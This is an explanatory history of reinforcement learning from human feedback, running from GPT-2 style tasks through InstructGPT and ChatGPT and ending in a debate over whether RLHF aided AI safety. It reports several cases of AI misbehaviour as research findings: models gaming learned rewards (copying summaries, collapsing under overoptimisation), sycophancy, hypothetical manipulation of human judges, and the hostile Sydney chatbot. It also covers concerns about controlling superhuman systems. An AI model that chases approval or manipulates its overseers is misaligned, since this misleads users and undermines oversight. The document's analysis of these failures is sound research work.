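In the first two tasks, the model read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. For these tasks, the team had already trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of books, so that its text would read more like a novel than a web page.

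Before collecting human feedback, the researchers tested the method on a smaller model with synthetic feedback. The feedback came from a program trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, which always chose the continuation it scored as most positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the method did nearly as well as training directly on the program's scores.

After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred its continuation to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happiness task and 86% in the descriptive one. For example, when an excerpt had three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, one of the happiness model's continuations had the constable stand up and smile at them. Labellers also preferred the happiness model to one trained on the review program's scores for 77% of excerpts, which suggests that cheerful product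 reviews are a poor guide to what makes a story cheerful.

Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference, and neither did collecting them online. In the Atari games, offline feedback had seriously hurt performance. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that it did not hurt the style tasks because they needed so little data. Earlier work had shown that a pretrained language model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The model also wrote some happy continuations before fine-tuning, whereas an untrained Pong player hardly ever wins a point.

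### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Many Reddit users end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short summary, so the researchers added "TL;DR:" to each text and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens. The main runs used 60,000 choices for each task, collected while the model trained. As in 2017, the team asked for more of them early on, and paused training whenever the labellers fell behind.

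The table shows how often labellers preferred the resulting model's summary to an alternative. For each figure, three labellers judged each of 1,024 texts, and the majority's choice was counted.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Same method with offline choices | 64% | 65% |
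| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time but lost to the article's first three sentences, so it had probably not mastered summarising. It mostly copied. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries. Where it copied from depended on the article. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative label. The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this does not show that the reward model had learned to reward anything other than copying.

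Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model for statements that the source did not support. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The model trained on human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly, swapping names or running separate sentences together. The instructions told labellers to mark down invented information and did not mention copying, so if a model sometimes copied, labellers would have preferred its summaries more often when it did.

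That explains the copying, but not the labellers' low opinion of the human-written summaries. The researchers thought these were accurate and gave the main point better, yet labellers preferred even the first three sentences of the original text for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. OpenAI concluded that the labellers wanted to work fast and had settled on a quick rule of choosing summaries that copied. The reward model learned this rule from them. As with OpenAI's robot hand of 2017, the learned reward could match the judges' choices perfectly and still be wrong. The high scores in the table come from the same pool of labellers who supplied the training data, so the scores are weak evidence that the summaries were good.

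Online collection made this hard to notice. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to return answers within about 30 minutes. It checked its freelancers by mixing in questions to which several trusted labellers had given the same answer. These test questions used text from the original GPT-2, so as the policy changed, they began to look different from the real ones. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers.

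Even honest labellers found the work hard. They might have to choose between an accurate summary that left out the main point and one that included it but got a name wrong. When two of the researchers picked the best of four summaries or continuations, they agreed with each other a little over 60% of the time and with the labellers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The team suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, since people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each is a fault.

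Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The model trained on 60,000 Reddit choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Runs also varied so much that the researchers could not rule out that chance explained part of the advantage of online data collection, and repeating runs with human labellers was too expensive.

### The sign error

During the project, somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, because the penalty for leaving ordinary language would have turned into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors cancelled for that term. In effect, the policy was maximising:

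−r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The model was therefore learning to write fluent English that labellers would rate as low as possible. The instructions for the happiness task told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Because labels were collected during training, labellers kept reading the results and marking them down, and each answer made the reward model better at predicting what they disliked. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues wished they had given labellers a way to stop the training, like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

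The accident is unusual among failures of learned rewards because the reward model was working. A model that has learned in detail what people want has also learned what they don't want, and here a single wrong sign caused the training to reward the latter.

### Better labels in 2020

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries and replaced online collection of judgments with the batches that Ziegler's team had recommended. Labellers compared a large batch of summaries, and the researchers retrained the models on everything collected so far before sending out another batch. Labellers didn't have to answer within half an hour, so there was time to check their work, and a fault in one part of the program no longer stopped all the others. Labellers now chose between two summaries, and the team eventually released about 65,000 of their comparisons.

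The team also changed how it worked with labellers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed the incentive to rush. The researchers spent a long time reading summaries themselves so that they could explain what made one good. They trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls, and kept checking how often labellers agreed with them.

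The models were larger versions of GPT, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and had already learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote. They were then trained further on human comparisons. Labellers judged the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries better than those of a supervised model about ten times its size, and preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 70% of the time. Length explained part of this preference, since labellers liked longer summaries and the models learned to use all the space allowed. Correcting for length lowered the figure to 65%.

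The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all their human feedback had been about Reddit posts. Adjusted for length, labellers' ratings of the larger model's news summaries were higher than their ratings of the human-written ones that came with the articles. The model had therefore learned more than the habits of Reddit.

The comparisons with people and with larger models have two limits. Reddit users write their summaries quickly, so beating them is not the same as beating a careful writer, and labellers gave the model's summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time. The team also didn't test how well ordinary supervised training would have worked if they had spent the same money on high-quality summaries. Human feedback clearly beat imitation of the existing summaries, but its lead over imitation of excellent ones might have been smaller. It also required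 a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 days on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over many.

### Optimising the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy more strongly against a learned reward. They trained a series of policies against the same reward model and varied only the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, while a weak one let it move further away to increase the predicted reward. Labellers then judged summaries from each policy.

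At first, the summaries improved as their predicted reward rose. OpenAI reports that the best ones had a predicted reward about equal to that of the top 1% of human-written summaries. As the predicted reward rose further, labellers rated the summaries lower, until they were worse than the starting model's. In one example, a man of 28 asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing.

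Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Atari games in 2018, when they trained new agents on a frozen reward model. The summary experiment went further by tracing the whole curve from improvement to collapse, as judged by people. The reward model was accurate on ordinary summaries, but this did not prevent the collapse, because it gave its highest scores to text unlike anything the labellers had compared.

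The KL penalty therefore keeps the prose readable and also limits how far the policy can move from the initial model to raise its predicted reward. Developers have to set that limit by asking people to judge the results, because the predicted reward does not show when the policy has moved too far. Moving further also brings smaller returns. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward requires about four times the divergence.

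### InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and ChatGPT

In 2022, the method moved from single tasks to almost anything a user might type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using requests from OpenAI's customers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. In one set of conversations, workers chose the more helpful of two responses. In another, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the less harmful response. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly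 different data collection. In 2026, post-training (the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text) still uses human comparisons, along with judgments by other AI models and automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

### What changed between 2017 and 2022

The central idea survived the move to language, but most of the surrounding machinery is different.

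| | 2017: games and robots | 2019: GPT-2 | 2020: Reddit summaries | 2022: InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Whole continuations or summaries | Whole summaries | Whole answers |
| Starting model | Random network | Pretrained GPT-2 | GPT model trained on human-written summaries | GPT-3 trained on labellers' demonstrations |
| Length of the decision problem | Long runs of play, with later rewards discounted | One text of up to 75 tokens | One summary | One answer |
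| Source of comparisons | Pairs, collected throughout training | Best of four, offline or online | Pairs, in batches | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers, mostly from the supervised model |
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One | One | One |
| Choice of questions | Pairs on which the reward models disagree | Sampled texts | Sampled texts | Sampled texts |
| Penalty or bonus | Bonus for varied actions | KL penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty, with some continued pretraining |
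| Algorithm | TRPO or A2C | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| Labellers | Contractors, sometimes the authors | Freelancers through Scale AI | About 80 contractors | About 40 screened contractors |

A summary takes seconds to read, so labellers could judge all of it instead of a clip. They didn't have to guess what would happen next, and the reward model no longer had to infer which moment had decided the choice. The texts in each comparison also answered the same prompt, whereas two Atari clips nearly always began in different situations.

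The move to text also shortened the decision problem. An Atari agent's action changes the game and may have consequences hundreds of steps later, whereas a language model's episode ends once it has answered a prompt and received a score. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", a comparison to slot machines that translation researchers had already used. The policy still writes one token at a time, and the KL penalty applies at each token, but nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete. A multi-turn conversation does not quite fit this description, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer.

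The most important change was the starting model. Christiano's agents began with random behaviour. A language model that began the same way would produce strings of unrelated tokens, and no number of comparisons between them would teach it to write a summary. Pretraining on ordinary text solved this exploration problem, which comparisons alone had failed to overcome in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues had got past it in that game by training on demonstrations, and the language-model work of 2020 and 2022 also used demonstrations, in a supervised step before the comparisons. For InstructGPT, the labellers wrote many of these demonstrations themselves.

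Fine-tuning can also damage what a pretrained model has already learned. The 2017 agents had no pretrained abilities to protect, so there was no reason to keep them near their starting policy. Christiano and colleagues needed only a bonus to keep the agent trying different actions while the reward model was changing. In language models, the KL penalty replaces that bonus, since it also discourages the policy from settling on a few phrases, but it did not preserve everything the model had learned from its original training text. Ouyang's team found that training on human feedback made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced this loss by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict its original training text, which made little difference to how much labellers liked the answers.

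Ziegler and colleagues used one reward model instead of three, so they could no longer select questions by how much the models disagreed. Earlier tests had found little benefit in this selection, but the main reason was probably the extra computation, because each additional reward model would have been another large language model to train and run. They noted that collecting data in batches suits active query selection, because it leaves time to choose the questions, but they left this to future work.

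The move away from online feedback is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. Christiano and colleagues had concluded that feedback must continue throughout training, and human choices collected online seemed to help with summaries in 2019. Collecting feedback in batches was a practical compromise. It kept some of the benefit because each new batch could include text from the latest policy, and the KL penalty limited how far the policy could drift between batches. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from models already trained with PPO. Bai and colleagues returned partway to online feedback, updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, and reported that this efficiently improved both the data and the models.

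Ranking several answers produced even more comparisons per prompt than the four-way choice. A labeller who ranks nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons after reading the prompt once. These comparisons are far from independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model memorised them in a single pass through the data. Treating all the comparisons for one prompt as a single training example solved this problem and saved computation, since the reward model had to score each answer only once.

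PPO replaced the older algorithms mainly because it had become available, a month after the Atari paper. It was also easier than TRPO to apply to very large networks.

Who the labellers were and how they worked mattered more with language models, because there was no longer a true score to check them against. In the games, researchers could tell when contractors had taught an agent something useless because its score fell. With text, the labellers' opinions were both the training signal and the measure of success. For InstructGPT, Ouyang's team tested applicants on how well they recognised harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Those hired agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first, so the model had not simply learned the quirks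 of a few individuals. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and they were judging answers to requests that other people had written. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe their model as aligned with the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, and don't claim that these represent human values in general.

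## Who deserves credit for the method, and was it good for AI safety?

Accounts of who invented RLHF differ, partly because writers use the name for different things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote on the web page for his November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano had "invented RLHF" at OpenAI. In his spoken introduction, he said Christiano "helped invent" it. *ASI existential risk*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), credits Christiano with developing it from the mid-2010s. Patel's spoken version is the most accurate of these, since the 2017 paper had six authors, though even they claimed less credit than that.

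### What the 2017 authors claimed

Christiano and colleagues wrote that other researchers had already considered learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. They said their algorithm took the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that they asked for comparisons much as Wilson had. They also acknowledged that TAMER had learned a reward function, though in much simpler settings. They described their "key contribution" as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), while the new robot tasks had dozens.

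Their account is mostly fair to the earlier work. They wrote that Akrour's group relied on hand-coded features. That may be true of the two papers they discussed, but the group's 2011 method built its features automatically from the robot's own log. The dates support the rest of their account.

| Part of the method | Early example |
|---|---|
| A formula that turns comparisons into scores | Zermelo, 1928; Bradley and Terry, 1952 |
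| People's rewards train a reinforcement learner | Cobot, 2000 |
| A model fitted to people's ratings supplies the reward | ELVIS, 2000 |
| Comparisons fit a utility function that guides the search for a policy | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 |
| The judge compares short segments | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 |
| A KL penalty keeps the policy near a pretrained model | Jaques and colleagues, 2016 |
| Deep networks learn the reward and the policy from people's comparisons | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
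| People's choices fine-tune a general-purpose language model | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |

If RLHF means fitting a model to human judgments and training a policy against it, Marilyn Walker did this in 2000 with her email system ELVIS. Her formula was much simpler than the reward model behind ChatGPT, but the basic idea was there well before 2017. Christiano's team made it work with deep networks and real people, which seems to have been a considerable achievement, given that Rahtz spent eight months trying to reproduce the result.

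Even more people share credit for the language-model version. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he had considered using only synthetic feedback for the first project, until Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped him try the method on a language model built from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team in 2018, which completed the GPT-2 project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team went on to work on summaries. Ryan Lowe led the effort to use the method in OpenAI's products, and that effort produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out.

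### Where later histories begin

Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to the two preference-based papers of 2011, one from Akrour's group in France and one from Cheng's in Germany. The French paper is much closer to modern RLHF, because the German method had no reward model. Christiano's team cited the German group's longer paper, but only as work on the general problem of learning from preferences.

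Lambert and colleagues start much further back, with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with how probable it is. They continue through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain, Frank Ramsey's work on probability in 1931, psychologists' experiments on reward in animals, and Richard Bellman's mathematics of control in the 1950s. They are tracing the history of the method's assumptions. Reward models rely on the assumption that a number can represent what a person wants, and they want to show where that assumption came from and why some economists reject it.

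Some of their details about recent work are wrong. They trace the use of RLHF on language models to DeepMind's reward modelling agenda of November 2018, but by then Christiano and Radford had tried it, and Kreutzer's group had used the 2017 approach to train a translation system on people's comparisons. They also say that Ziegler's GPT-2 project covered general benchmarks and that summarisation came later, but two of the project's four tasks were summarisation.

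Nathan Lambert has since written a book on RLHF with a history chapter that runs from TAMER to ChatGPT. The published chapter improves on an early outline, the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics*, which listed only Christiano and others under early work on preferences. In the print edition, Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF*, Lambert warns that the chapter is not comprehensive and deliberately concentrates on work that led to ChatGPT. That is reasonable for a book about language models, but starting with TAMER in 2008 leaves out the earlier work on Cobot, ELVIS and Sophie's Kitchen.

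By 2017, researchers had begun to overlook the earliest work. Christiano and colleagues' review of earlier research does not mention Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen or ELVIS, although it does list Sugiyama's paper on dialogue. A *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, which Mouhssine Rifaki of Stanford last updated in April 2026, has nothing older than the Atari paper among its first six entries. One list is weak evidence, and students of language models have little need to read about Mountain Car. Lambert and colleagues also found little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in writing on RLHF, even though that method too infers a reward function from what people do. The 2017 paper did discuss it in the introduction.

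### From "human preferences" to RLHF

The titles of the main papers show roughly when the vocabulary changed. The 2017, 2018 and 2019 titles all contain "human preferences". OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries and the 2022 InstructGPT paper have "human feedback" in their titles instead, and the title of Anthropic's 2022 paper on its assistant contains the full phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

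The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" was an ordinary description before it became a name. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" to describe TAMER, COACH and the prosthetic arm, all of which learned from scores or button presses. They added that these methods were less similar to their own. A month later, Nguyen's group used the exact phrase, without "actual", about translation. Kaufmann and colleagues credit its use as a name to a 2021 paper from Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and to OpenAI's publications of 2022.

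At first, RLHF was another name for preference-based reinforcement learning, and Kaufmann and colleagues say that the 2017 authors used the older name. That name doesn't appear in their paper's abstract, introduction or review of earlier work, which describe learning from "preferences" and "human feedback". RLHF has since come to cover other kinds of feedback besides comparisons, though some people use the term more narrowly. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* complained in 2023 that some used it only for PPO against a reward model, while others applied it to any reinforcement learning with rewards from human reviewers.

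Who came first depends largely on what "RLHF" means. Cobot's users were doing RLHF in the broad sense in the summer of 2000. The narrow sense requires PPO, which excludes even the Atari paper.

### Christiano's case for the work

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, in reply to people in AI safety who thought RLHF had done more harm than good. He believed the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge a system's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well in training and then do great damage before anyone could react.

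Before 2017, however, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to objected that human judgments were too expensive to train anything on. They took no interest in the method's deeper problems because they thought it was impractical. Christiano wanted to remove this objection so that people would work on the deeper problems. He argued that it is hard to interest anyone in a flaw of a system that nobody has built, and that researchers learn more about failures by causing them than by arguing about them. More ambitious plans, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, also depend on learning a reward from an expensive judge, so somebody had to get that part working.

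The research on summaries gives Christiano some support. Stiennon's team could measure reward hacking in a language model because they had a working reward model for it to exploit. Christiano wrote that each RLHF project needs its own argument that it deals with an important failure, and he did not claim that every improvement to RLHF helps with alignment.

In the discussion below the essay, he also said that the most convincing argument against the work's value was that the next steps hadn't worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. This meant he could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that suited smaller models. He said he had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but had been wrong by a factor of about 100.

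### Did RLHF speed up AI?

The longest argument in the comments on the essay was with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where it appeared. Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought earlier chatbots had failed commercially mainly because their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave OpenAI enough control to release one. In his view, ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, and later pointed to an estimate by the bank UBS that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any previous consumer application.

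Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3, and that OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for anyone to try. He said the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and would soon have found out anyway. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also expected that others would have built RLHF without him, such as John Schulman, whose team he believed had made ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman had safety motives too, and said that no other laboratory working on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI.

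The two were closer on the figures than their tone suggested. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept that. They differed over how much time it cost:

| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | Time by which it brought powerful AI closer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
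| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher because he expected the new money to go more directly into building very powerful systems, and he allowed for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. None of these numbers is based on measurement, and Christiano called the first a wild guess.

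Two similar models that OpenAI released in 2022 provided some evidence on the narrower question of whether RLHF made a better product than supervised training. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and text-davinci-002 only by supervised methods. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. But text-davinci-002 had learned partly from outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison tests the value of PPO and a reward model, not the value of human feedback. The two models may also have differed in other ways, such as their pretraining data.

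A few weeks after the essay appeared, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile conversations with users. Habryka took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on a guess about its training by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and neither of those had used RLHF. Gwern made the more useful point that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. So even if RLHF improves average scores only modestly, it could still determine whether a company dares to release a chatbot. This supports Habryka's view, but one badly behaved product with an uncertain training history can't prove it.

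One commenter used the claim that others would have built RLHF anyway to criticize Christiano. If it was true, his work had made no difference, and if it was false, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner. That is right, but developing RLHF sooner gave companies more time to sell it as well as giving safety researchers more time to study it.

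### Would success have been a problem too?

Nielsen made the strongest recent version of this criticism in April 2025, and added a discussion of RLHF that June. He accepts that RLHF made ChatGPT more polite, which users, governments and the press welcomed, and thinks this helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. In his view, the main danger is the power that such systems would give anyone who used them, for instance to design a virus. He argues that alignment makes the systems easier to sell but doesn't keep that power from armies and criminals, who can adapt the same techniques for their own purposes. He therefore thinks many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

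Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but does harm if the swimmer trains nothing else. He would rather see people strengthen governments and defences outside the AI companies. This is a serious objection to treating alignment as the whole of safety. But judging RLHF in particular also requires an estimate of how much it sped up AI development, which he doesn't offer.

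Christiano's essay partly answers this. He thought it unwise to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against taxation. He also feared that holding back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face faster, more abrupt progress. He preferred powerful systems to arrive gradually, because he expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems that were nearly dangerous. Habryka's worry about the race is a reason to doubt this, since racing companies may not stop to let researchers catch up.

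### Models that look good to their judges

The other main criticism is that RLHF teaches a model to win approval, whether or not it deserves it. OpenAI's robot hand and GPT-2's copied summaries were early examples. In chatbots, a common form of the problem is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic researchers first documented it systematically in 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues mention two worse possibilities: an agent might exploit errors in human judgment, or manipulate its teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

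These failures should become harder to detect as models improve. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says RLHF works "pretty well" for current models but predicts it will fail for superhuman ones, because people can't reliably supervise work they don't understand. If the method also hides the faults of weaker models, developers may trust it longer than they should.

Christiano agreed that some bad behaviour looks fine, and he had never expected plain RLHF to be enough. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, which criticises the method, repeats his description of it as a "basic solution". But Christiano disagreed that RLHF stops anyone from studying the problem. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results, which makes it easier to produce realistic examples of deception. And if developers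 couldn't use RLHF to cover up faults, he expected them to find cruder ways to do it.

Some critics wanted developers to rely on models that only imitate human text. They argued that such models stay close to what people might write, while a model trained for reward may find strategies that no person would. Christiano thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness, but he was unsure and wanted experiments. He added that most of the changes these critics complained of appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

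Current models offer evidence for both sides. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the safety researcher David Dalrymple finds them more aligned than he expected, although he still puts the risk of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity at 5% or more. The article itself concludes that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared, but that the hardest part, controlling systems more capable than their overseers, remains untouched. It is hard to tell how much of the models' good behaviour comes from human feedback, because developers now combine it with several other kinds of training.

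Christiano has become more worried. In his interview with Patel, shortly after he joined OpenAI's board, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. According to Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. In 2023, he had defended RLHF as a first step that would free people to work on harder problems. If his new estimate is right, they may have a year left to do that work, so even the few weeks in dispute with Habryka would matter.
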